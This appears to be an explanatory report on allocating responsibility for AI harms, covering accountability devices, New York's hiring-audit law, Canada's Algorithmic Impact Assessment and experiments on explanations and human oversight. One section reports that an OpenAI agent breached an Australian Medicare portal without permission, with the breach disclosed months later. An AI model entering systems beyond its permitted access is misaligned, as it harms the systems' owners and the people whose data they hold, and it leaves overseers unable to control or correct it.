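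The experts agreed particularly that developers are responsible for risks from malicious use and AI system failures. Saeri and colleagues argue that for risks such as cyberattacks and misaligned AI, organisations further down the supply chain would act too late or on too small a scale. For inequality and the concentration of power, they look more to competition policy and labour protections, which only governments can provide. The experts disagreed more about actors in the middle of the scale. For example, more data might not settle whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harms caused by several interacting AI systems, because the answer depends on values.

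One limitation of the survey is that its definition of responsibility combined the duty to act, the ability to act and the extent to which an actor causes the harm. A rating of 5 could therefore mean that developers should fix a problem, can fix it, or created it. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America.

Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share responsibility and none takes it. They also fear that competition may tempt developers to press governments for weaker rules, which would weaken both of the groups with the most responsibility. Regulators are a forum to which developers answer, but they are also actors who should answer to somebody for how well they enforce the rules.

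### What each device leaves behind

Organisations and lawmakers use several devices to allocate responsibility. Each leaves a record, but often no outsider can act on it.

| Device | Record | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner and sign-off | A name, a date and the residual risk accepted | Usually a superior or the board |
| Separate checking team | A review that may contradict the developers | The board, if the team reports to it |
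| AI Act, Article 17(1)(m) | The division of responsibilities among the provider's managers and staff | The authority that supervises the market |
| NIST's Govern function | Documented roles and lines of communication | The organisation itself |
| EU code of practice | An account of who oversees, owns, monitors and checks risks | The provider's board and the EU's AI Office |

A signed statement is most useful when it records what the signatory knew. An executive who signs only that the residual risk is acceptable can later claim that nobody mentioned people with several jobs. The statement could include their rate of fruitless investigations (5%, against 3.3% for everyone else) and the assumption that they make up a tenth of applicants. A forum could then ask why the software kept running after their number doubled. Dykstra recommends keeping a register of what remains unknown and tracking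 the assumptions behind a decision, so that people notice when one no longer holds. The seniority of the signatory matters too, and Canada requires more senior approval for systems with greater impact.

Developers want to launch their system, so having other people check it addresses a conflict of interest. But the checkers may still depend on the same manager for their budget. Daniel Ho of Stanford University told the National Academies workshop in 2024 that external oversight is critical and that somebody should be able to audit the auditors. He also thought the design of auditing institutions could matter more than additional evaluations. He listed features that rules could standardise, including what auditors examine, what they disclose, and who selects, pays and accredits them.

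Article 17(1) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that includes "an accountability framework" (point (m)). The framework must set out which managers and staff are responsible for each part of the quality management system, including risk management, data and reports of serious incidents. Authorities can ask to see the documentation, and any fine falls on the company. However, the duty doesn't begin until December 2027 for systems like the welfare software, and it covers only providers. The agency therefore wouldn't have to record under Article 17 who decided to suspend payments, although the provider would have to record who decided to score income variation.

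Under the Govern function of NIST's framework, the people who manage AI risks should be "empowered, responsible, and trained", and everyone in the organisation should know their roles. The requirement that they be empowered addresses a problem practitioners described to Rismani and colleagues, in which teams assess a risk but can't act on what they find. But the framework is voluntary and does not specify a forum. Solon Barocas, a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell University, noted at the National Academies workshop that it doesn't push any specific institutional arrangement. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, a research institute, considered this flexibility sensible while auditing practice is still changing, but suggested adding a playbook of examples.

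The EU's code of practice is more specific, because it divides responsibility for the risks of the most capable general-purpose models into four roles. Companies that sign it promise to give the people in these roles enough resources, and they send the AI Office their safety frameworks and reports on their models. The code therefore comes closest of the five devices to providing a forum both inside and outside the company. But signing is voluntary, and the AI Office represents the public only indirectly.

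There is little direct evidence that any of these devices reduces harm. Checking this would require comparing similar organisations with and without them, which is difficult because organisations that name risk owners carefully probably manage risks better in other ways too. Researchers and official auditors have looked more closely at a law that requires outside audits and publication.

### New York's law on hiring tools

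New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

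The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers only to report the ratio, so a tool can have a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

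The law took effect without making clear which employers it covers. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use, and outsiders can't check.

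Wright and colleagues also point out that employers have financial reasons not to find out whether their tools are biased. They put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, whereas publishing a bad result could expose an employer to a much more expensive discrimination case. The law puts its duties on employers, although most of them lease the tools from vendors, who hold the data and build the models. This reverses the rule that responsibility should fall on those with the information and capability.

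Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. Their search turned up 44 reports covering 116 audits, but they found reports from only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Different employers sometimes published what appeared to be the same results, and the researchers could not always establish why. A plausible explanation is that the law allows auditors to pool data from several users of a tool. Pooling also means that an employer could publish an audit with little or no data about its own applicants. At least one audit used randomly generated scores.

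Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits reported missing data of this kind. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known applicants in a group, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the true selection rate must lie within these limits:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The limits assume that all the missing applicants belong to that group, and that the tool selected none of them (the lower limit) or all of them (the upper limit). In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. The selection rate for women could then be anywhere from 40/120 (33%) to 60/120 (50%). If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. When the researchers calculated these limits for the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below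 0.8. This is an extreme case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that they resemble the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

An auditor's independence doesn't help much if the law leaves the task vague. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), note that the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring decision, and largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor had declared that tools "passed" even when data on sex or race were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

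The people the law should protect have trouble using it. Metcalf told the National Academies workshop that job seekers would struggle to understand the reports. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes how New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. Job seekers also had trouble complaining. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

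All five of Wieringa's elements are present in Local Law 144, but most are weak. Employers are the actors, but they can decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The department is the forum, but complaints often didn't reach it and it missed most of the potential problems. Employers must publish figures but need not justify them, and the law sets no minimum standard for the results. The only consequences under the law are for failing to audit, publish or notify, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

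Still, the possibility of a penalty changed some employers' behavior. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools even without enforcement. Whether this helped applicants depends on how those employers then hired, since people can discriminate too and the law doesn't require an audit of human decisions.

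The Comptroller's audit was a better example of accountability than the law it examined. An outside forum questioned the department, judged its enforcement "ineffective" and published the result. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, such as training staff to handle complaints and asking companies to demonstrate their tools. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, but this advice concerns the department's work in general. It is too early to know whether job applicants will benefit. The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness, because it relies on agencies to report which tools they use, as City & State (2026) noted in covering another of the Comptroller's reports.

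### A late warning and a promise of auditors

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

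The actor in this case was clearly OpenAI, which owned the agent, and the forum was clearly the Australian government. The relationship between them was missing for three months because the government didn't know about the breach and so couldn't question the company. There was a clear standard for the breach itself, since nobody should enter a health portal without permission, but apparently no effective rule about how soon to report it. Without such a rule, the company that caused the problem may also decide when anyone can ask about it. The consequences so far have been mainly public criticism and plans for stricter rules. A duty to notify the owner of any system that an agent breaches, within a fixed number of days, would have supplied most of what was missing.

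In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the White House that they would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Because the promise identifies who must act and sets a deadline, it is easy to check whether they kept it. The safety team and the auditor could also hold each company to account, though both are inside or close to it. Some of the criteria, the minimum standards for internal controls, are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what to audit against.

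The commitments are voluntary, so the consequences of breaking them are likely to be political. Political consequences count under Bovens's definition, and a company that depends on government contracts or export licences may take them seriously. But they depend on how much the current administration cares about the commitments, and one that wants rapid AI development may not press companies very hard to keep them.

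Local Law 144 suggests checking who controls the auditors and what powers they have when the companies announce them. An auditor adds expertise but is a weak forum if the company chooses, pays and can dismiss them, and they report only to its managers. The auditor would have more influence if they could see incident records, report directly to the board and inform the authorities. In the Medicare case, an auditor with those powers could have seen the records in July and asked why nobody had told Australia.

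## How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment combines the requirements

Canada's federal government combines understandability, human involvement and accountability in one compulsory method. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants software to make or support decisions about people must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score determines what the department must explain, how much it can leave to the software and who must approve the system. The government launched the directive in March 2019 and has required new systems to comply since April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest amendments to 24 June 2025.

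The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, so a ranking that officials are free to ignore still counts. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists examples that include determining who is eligible for benefits, deciding whom to hire for the public service and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The directive wouldn't bind the welfare agency, which belongs to a city, but a federal department that used the same software to choose whom to investigate would have to complete the assessment. Research projects and systems still in testing are exempt, as are systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020.

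### Who answers and what the public sees

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, and the department that wants the system fills it in. The Secretariat works for the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government spending and administration. As of May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risks and 41 about mitigation, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. An earlier version had 51 and 34.

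The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible for completing the assessment. The Secretariat recommends a team that combines knowledge of the service, its clients, the data and the system's design. The department must consult its lawyers before it develops or buys the system. Under the guidance, teams should also involve privacy officials and diversity specialists. In *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), officials say mixed teams do better than IT staff working alone.

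The team answers the questions when it starts designing the system and again before the system goes into use. The department publishes the second set of results, including the impact level and the reasons for it, on the Open Government Portal in English and French. Departments must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever they change what the system does or where they use it.

### From answers to an impact level

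The risk questions produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points, and the mitigation questions produce a separate score of up to 77. The last column of the table shows the points a hypothetical federal department gives its own version of the investigation software.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
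| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **95** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 62 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

If R is the raw impact score and M the mitigation score, the rule for the current score is:

current score = R, if M is less than 80% of 77

current score = 0.85 × R, if M is at least 80% of 77

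The department then divides the current score by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

The invented system's raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which would put it at Level III. The deduction requires at least 80% of the 77 available mitigation points, or 61.6, so the system just qualifies with 62. The 15% deduction lowers its current score to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, which moves it to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at Level III. An older result published by the Government of Canada shows the same deduction for a real system, from a raw score of 54 to a current score of 46.

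There is a good argument for rewarding mitigation, since better data, records of each decision and a working appeal process can all reduce harm, and some departments may not bother with them if they get no credit. However, the reward is all or nothing, so a department that raises its mitigation points from 20 to 60 does not improve its score. The deduction is also the same whether the measures halve the number of fruitless investigations or barely change it.

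Mitigation lowers a system's level only if its raw score is fairly close to the level below. A Level III system can drop to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59% of the maximum, and a Level IV system can drop to Level III only if its raw score is below about 88%. This limits how far a department can reduce its duties, but a department whose system is near a boundary may still be tempted to work on the few points that would change the level.

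The weights are debatable too. The questions on the decision and its impact are worth 60 points in total, only slightly more than the 55 for data. A system that scored all 60 of those points and none elsewhere would reach 36%, which is Level II. A real system would nearly always score points for its data or design as well, but it would need about 26 more points to reach Level III, however badly it could affect people.

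A more serious problem is that the instructions tell a team that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate the risks. If the invented department didn't know the answers behind 12 of its 95 risk points, its raw score would be 83, or 49%, and the system would be at Level II without any deduction. The second round of answers should correct this, but only if the team has found out more by then.

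### What each level triggers

The next table is based on the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which set out the proposed wording for the June 2025 amendments. The numbering in the current guidance differs in places from the proposal's, so some details of the duties may also have changed. The deputy head in the last row is a department's most senior civil servant.

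| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | In plain language, wherever people use the service | As Level I | Must also direct people to the published explanation | As Level III | Understandability |
| Explanation | A published account of how the system works in general | Also an individual explanation if a decision denies a benefit or service, or involves regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II | Understandability and accountability |
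| Peer review | None | At least one expert, with the review or a summary published | As Level II | At least two experts, with the review or a summary published | Accountability |
| Human involvement in the decision | The system can decide alone, but people check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III | Human involvement (oversight) |
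| Training | How to use and explain the system, at a high level | As Level I | Recurring, and includes technical aspects | As Level III | Understandability and human involvement (oversight) |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board | Accountability |

The individual explanation serves two requirements because it gives the applicant something to challenge. It must describe the main factors behind the system's output, including the weight the system gave them, and how officials used that output. The department must also tell people how to contest a decision. For the invented system, this would help an applicant who lost her support, but it might not help one who was only investigated, since the department could argue that it had denied her nothing. Applicants could face a similar problem under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

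Peer review mainly serves accountability, because outside experts judge the system and the public can read at least a summary of their conclusions. But the reviewers cannot stop a launch themselves, and they are specialists, so consulting them is not participation by the people the system affects. At Level II and above, departments must also complete a "Gender-based Analysis Plus", which examines how the project might affect different groups. Analysts can do this from data without speaking to anyone in those groups.

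For the invented system, the 62nd mitigation point removes the duty to have a person make the final decision. It also moves approval down from the deputy head to the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, and reduces the training that staff need. Peer review and individual explanations stay the same. Human overseers have performed poorly in experiments, so a person making the final decision might not have caught many errors. But an applicant would no longer be assured that somebody had looked at her file before the decision, and she may never notice the mitigation measures that took the place of that assurance.

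Some duties apply at every level. Under the proposed wording, every department must test a system for accuracy and unintended bias before using it, monitor the results, and record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff override the system. It must use these records to find and correct problems. For example, records of overrides and complaints together could help a department find a pattern like the one among people with several jobs.

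The amendments proposed in 2024 were meant to close some gaps in the requirements for Level I systems, the lowest level. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, these systems needed no notice, training or special approval. One of the published Government of Canada *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that helps decide which claims staff should handle first. It had a raw score of 30 with no deduction, which put it at Level I, so the department had no duty to give notice. Under the proposal, the department would have to tell people about the system, and an assistant deputy minister would have to approve it.

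The proposal also removed the option of publishing a system's specifications in an academic journal instead of having the system peer reviewed. But it dropped the duty to release government-owned source code. The fourth review justified this by noting that no other government code has to be public. Few applicants would read the code, but journalists and researchers could have examined it for them.

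### How many systems have an assessment

Departments have published few assessments. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, published in The Conversation, reports 18. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them concerning immigration. Departments have published more since, including one in March 2026 for an assistant that helps staff handle problems with public servants' pay (Government of Canada, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)*).

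By contrast, the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced that the first federal register of AI listed more than 400 systems at 42 institutions. Dividing 22 by 400 gives 5.5%, but this is not a compliance rate. The two figures are more than a year apart, and the register includes early research and trials, which don't need an assessment, as well as AI that does not help decide anything about a client. But the directive also covers simple rule-based software that may not count as AI.

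To measure coverage, somebody would have to list every system in use that falls under the directive and check whether each has a published assessment. The register could make this much easier. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, suggested that the register link to each system's assessment, and noted that the portal has only some of the assessments it should (Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*). But the government compiled the first version of the register partly from published assessments, so a system whose department never completed one could be missing from both the register and the portal.

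An unpublished internal government report also warned that the rules were too narrow and could damage public trust, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*. The government widened the directive's scope in 2023. In 2024 it proposed removing the exemption for bodies that report directly to Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

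The workload will probably grow. The government plans to spend $1 billion on adopting AI in departments and services, and to cut the public service by 10% by 2029 (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*). More systems may therefore need an assessment and, at Levels III and IV, a human decision, with fewer people to do both.

### What the answers leave out

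The 2023 paper *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* examined a completed assessment of a Canadian tool that reads employee reviews. The paper criticised a series of subjective yes-or-no questions that left no room to elaborate, such as whether "the stakes of the decision" were very high. The assessment contained little about why the tool might cause harm, and its questions on training data covered only the general type of data, so a reader could learn that a system was risky without learning what to change.

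The government has since added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more space for explanations. One question proposed in the fourth review was whether the department had checked if any variable could be a proxy for a protected characteristic, meaning that it indirectly reveals something like race or disability. This question is useful for the welfare software because income variation could be related to several such characteristics. But a "yes" only shows that the team checked, and the developer and the applicant both need to know what the team found.

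Another proposed question was how the system affects people it wrongly includes or overlooks. This would prompt a team to consider fruitless investigations, which the card for the housing benefit assistant omitted. The team would choose an answer from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", so the result would still depend on whose experience the team had in mind.

Departments have also lacked a standard for judging their answers. A witness who had worked on the directive told members of Parliament that departments had looked for one, but nobody had developed it, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. In January 2025, the government published a guide to peer review that defines a process and roles for departments and reviewers (Government of Canada, 2025). The guide should make reviews more consistent, but it doesn't define how many fruitless investigations are too many.

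### Whether affected persons have a say

The questionnaire includes four questions about consultation, covering whom the department consulted and when, whether those people raised concerns, and how the department will respond. The guidance mentions clients and groups that represent them among the people a team might consult, but none of the duties in the table requires a department to consult them.

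The scoring gives departments little reason to consult clients voluntarily. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and the other measures are worth 67, which is more than the 62 needed for the deduction. The invented department therefore moved down a level with no points for consultation. A department might also earn some consultation points by consulting its own lawyers and privacy officials, without involving any applicants.

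For the third review of the directive, in 2022, the government consulted more than 30 outside groups, including universities, civil society organisations, unions and the Canadian Human Rights Commission. Some of them may represent affected persons well. But people who comment on a directive don't know which systems a particular department will build, so they can't tell it facts that matter for one of those systems, such as that employers of casual staff issue late payslips.

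Applicants would also have to find and understand the published results. The file for the claims system is 20 pages long, and its three scores mean little to someone who doesn't know the formula. The plain-language notice and the general explanation are probably more useful to most people, and at Levels III and IV the notice must direct people to the explanation. The full answers are better suited to journalists, researchers and advocates who can compare systems. There seems to be no published test of whether applicants understand any of these documents, or whether the individual explanation helps them decide whether to appeal.

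### Departments that score themselves

The department that wants the system answers the questions that determine its own duties. It may want a lower impact level because it has promised savings or set a launch date, and a lower level means fewer reviewers and less senior approval. Many answers are matters of judgement, so this pressure can affect the score even if staff answer honestly. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the federal AI register, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out.

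The Secretariat oversees compliance, and departments must be ready to show evidence for their answers on request. Publication also lets outsiders challenge answers that look wrong. Under the 2024 proposal, peer reviewers must examine the assessment as well as the system. However, Level I systems need no peer review, so if a department scores its own system at that level, no peer reviewer checks the score.

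The fourth review aimed to "increase and verify" departments' compliance, and its proposals are the closest thing to a government response to this objection. The assistant deputy minister would have to approve each assessment before publication. Before launch, they would also approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective, transparent and compliant with the directive, and send it to the Secretariat. The Secretariat would publish a yearly overview of what departments reported. The government says the 2025 amendments strengthened "senior-level accountability", which is consistent with these proposals.

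In terms of the five elements of accountability, the changes name the actor and require a regular account to a forum outside the department. The forum is still part of the same government, however, and although departments must send the summary, the proposal doesn't require the Secretariat to approve it. The assistant deputy minister may be the person who most wants the system, so their signature doesn't provide a second opinion on the score.

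The Secretariat could check departments' scores directly by taking a random sample of systems, including some at Level I, and having an independent team answer the same questions from the same evidence. If the team and the departments often reached different levels, the questions would need clearer definitions or the departments would need closer supervision. If the departments' scores were also consistently lower, that would be evidence that their interest in the outcome was affecting their answers.

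## Whether the requirements can be met together

Canada's directive puts plain-language notices, human decisions and named approvers into one procedure, so the requirements can at least be combined on paper. In practice, work on one may undo or crowd out work on another. Human involvement covers both participation and oversight, so an organisation must combine four things (understandability, participation, oversight and accountability), and problems could arise between any two of them.

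### Contradiction, interference and cost

People who say that two requirements conflict can mean three different things.

Two requirements contradict each other if no method could meet both. If the welfare agency promised a tenants' council a veto over the software and also promised the director the final say, it would have to withdraw one of the promises. A single working method that meets both requirements is enough to show that they don't contradict each other.

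Two requirements interfere with each other if meeting one makes the other harder to meet. For example, if the agency adds an explanation to every score and this leads investigators to believe more of the wrong scores, better understandability has made oversight worse. To establish this, someone has to change how well one requirement is met and measure the effect on the other.

Often, though, the requirements conflict only because money and time are limited. An investigator who spends an hour a day preparing answers for the city council checks fewer files, but the agency could hire another investigator. One test is whether doubling the budget would remove the conflict.

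### Explanations and oversight

Overseers need some understanding of a system to correct it, so understandability and oversight ought to support each other. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chart of an AI's ethnic bias would make people's own decisions fairer. They asked 48 people in the United States, not recruited for legal expertise, to grant or deny parole to offenders. Half the participants were black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each group.

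The researchers built the cases from real criminal records, copying each history across all four combinations of race and sex so that neither characteristic predicted who would reoffend. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and the chart, in varying order. The chart showed the size and direction of the AI's overall bias as a line, and each characteristic's contribution to that bias as a bar.

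In the experiment, bias meant a difference between groups in how often the AI was right when it recommended denying parole. If 70% of the white candidates it would refuse went on to reoffend, but only 50% of the black candidates it would refuse, the bias would be 20 percentage points. For a real model, Daish and colleagues propose shuffling one characteristic at a time and recording how much the bias changes. The experiment used no real model. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random number generator produced the values in the charts.

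| Measure | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Correct share of parole denials | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gap in accuracy between black and white candidates, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in accuracy between male and female candidates, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

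Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer. However, the shrinking gaps may have little to do with the charts, because participants decided a different number of cases in each condition. When someone decides only four cases for each race, one lucky guess changes the accuracy for that race by 25 points. The researchers also ignored the direction of each person's gap, so chance differences in opposite directions could not cancel out. For an unbiased person who is right with probability p in n cases for each race, the average gap from chance alone is roughly:

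expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.6, this comes to about 28 points for four cases per race, 20 for eight and 14 for 16. The gaps in the experiment were slightly smaller in every condition. The gap between the sexes also shrank by about as much as the gap between the races, although the charts covered only ethnic bias. Daish and colleagues had judged from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but this arithmetic suggests that they could account for most of the improvement.

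The rise in correct denials is also hard to interpret. Half the candidates reoffended, so someone who is right 60% of the time should normally be right in more than half of their denials. People deciding alone averaged 45%, which suggests a problem with small counts, perhaps because anyone who granted parole to every candidate scored zero.

The less favorable results are easier to accept. The charts made the tool significantly harder to use and did not significantly change how often people followed the AI. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. The charts also could not have helped anyone catch a particular mistake, because they described the model as a whole and contained random values.

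Earlier experiments gave more reason to worry that explanations interfere with oversight. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, and the teams did no better than when the AI displayed only its confidence. Daish and colleagues cite another experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, in which explanations had no significant effect on trust and could make joint decisions less accurate.

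In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight characteristics, and its workings were either visible or hidden. People were best at predicting the model's estimates when it used two characteristics and its workings were visible. But people who could see the workings were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them.

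An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive reduces both hits and false overrides, without improving the overseer's sensitivity.

Later work has clarified when explanations help. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes and an AI that suggested the way out. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion much easier to check. When checking remained laborious, people had little reason to do it. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference on average to how well people and AI performed together, as one would expect if most explanations don't make checking easier.

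The welfare investigators learn nothing they can check from a note that having four employers added 0.12 to an applicant's score. If the software linked to the payslip from which it took the applicant's income, an investigator could find a misreading in seconds.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) changed the procedure instead of the explanation, for example by making people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. This reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An agency that chooses its screens by asking investigators which one is clearest or easiest could therefore pick one that weakens oversight. A larger budget would not remove this interference, but the maze experiments count against any claim that explanations and oversight contradict each other.

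### Accountability and oversight

Making overseers answer for their work could lead them to check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was usually right. Sometimes the aid failed to report a problem that was visible on the gauges, and sometimes it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. A student who relied on the aid would overlook the problem in the first case and carry out the instruction in the second.

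Some students learned before starting that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and the researchers varied what they had to justify. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for narrower goals, such as responding quickly, did not bring the same benefit.

In an agency with daily targets, an investigator who has to explain each week why she cleared only 30 files is being held accountable for speed. Adding accountability that rewards fast approval could make oversight worse, even though the agency would appear to meet both requirements better.

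The students had no careers at stake, so professionals may react differently. In an earlier study, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots they would be accountable made no difference to their errors, perhaps because professional pilots already feel as accountable as an experimenter could make them. Pilots who said they felt more accountable made fewer errors, but the researchers could not assign that feeling at random, so careful pilots may have been more likely to report it.

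Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) helps explain why results vary. People think most self-critically when they know in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and whose views they don't know. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. For example, an investigator whose manager complains only about missed fraud can protect herself by confirming every high score.

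Newer studies of oversight don't settle whether this holds for AI advice, because neither the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment nor the trial with judges varied what the overseers were held accountable for. The Joint Research Centre's participants were reluctant to challenge their employer's guidelines, which is consistent with Lerner and Tetlock's account. A better test would randomly assign investigators to justify their accuracy, their speed or nothing, and count how many planted errors they caught and how many correct scores they overrode.

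Oversight can also make accountability harder. Each reviewer the agency adds is another person for the director to blame, and the least powerful reviewer may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over. The agency can limit this by recording who set the target and who designed the screen, which takes little work.

### Documents and accountability

A document may influence whom people hold responsible as well as what they know. Johnson and Heidari studied this in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom experiment with 38 university students. The students took roles such as machine learning scientist or product manager. Each team completed one of three existing impact assessments for one of two imaginary systems that generated content. The students answered questionnaires before and after.

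Johnson and Heidari found preliminary evidence that completing an assessment can change how people see a system's risks and how much responsibility they assign to AI experts for dealing with harm. Bogucka and colleagues go slightly too far in citing the study as showing that a template's design influences these perceptions. The study divided 38 students among three templates and two systems, so differences between the templates are hard to separate from differences between the teams. The students also filled in the templates themselves, so the results don't show how reading a finished report affects a council member.

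If the effect is real, an organisation could use it to its advantage. A form with a long section on the investigator's duties and one line on the provider's might lead everyone who completes it to see errors as the investigator's fault. A clear form can therefore make an unfair division of blame look natural, although better documents and better accountability don't contradict each other here. Comparing two versions of a form that differ only in their description of responsibility would show how large the effect is.

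Some systems may never be fully understandable to anyone who has to answer for them. Dykstra argues that partial understanding can be accountable if it meets six conditions. Someone has to set its limits and state the assumptions, provide evidence that others can inspect, and assign responsibility. The remaining unknowns must be visible, people must be able to act on what they know, and somebody must update the record as the system changes. The welfare agency's director could meet these conditions without understanding the scoring formula. She would need to know which groups the provider had tested, what nobody had tested, and who could stop the software.

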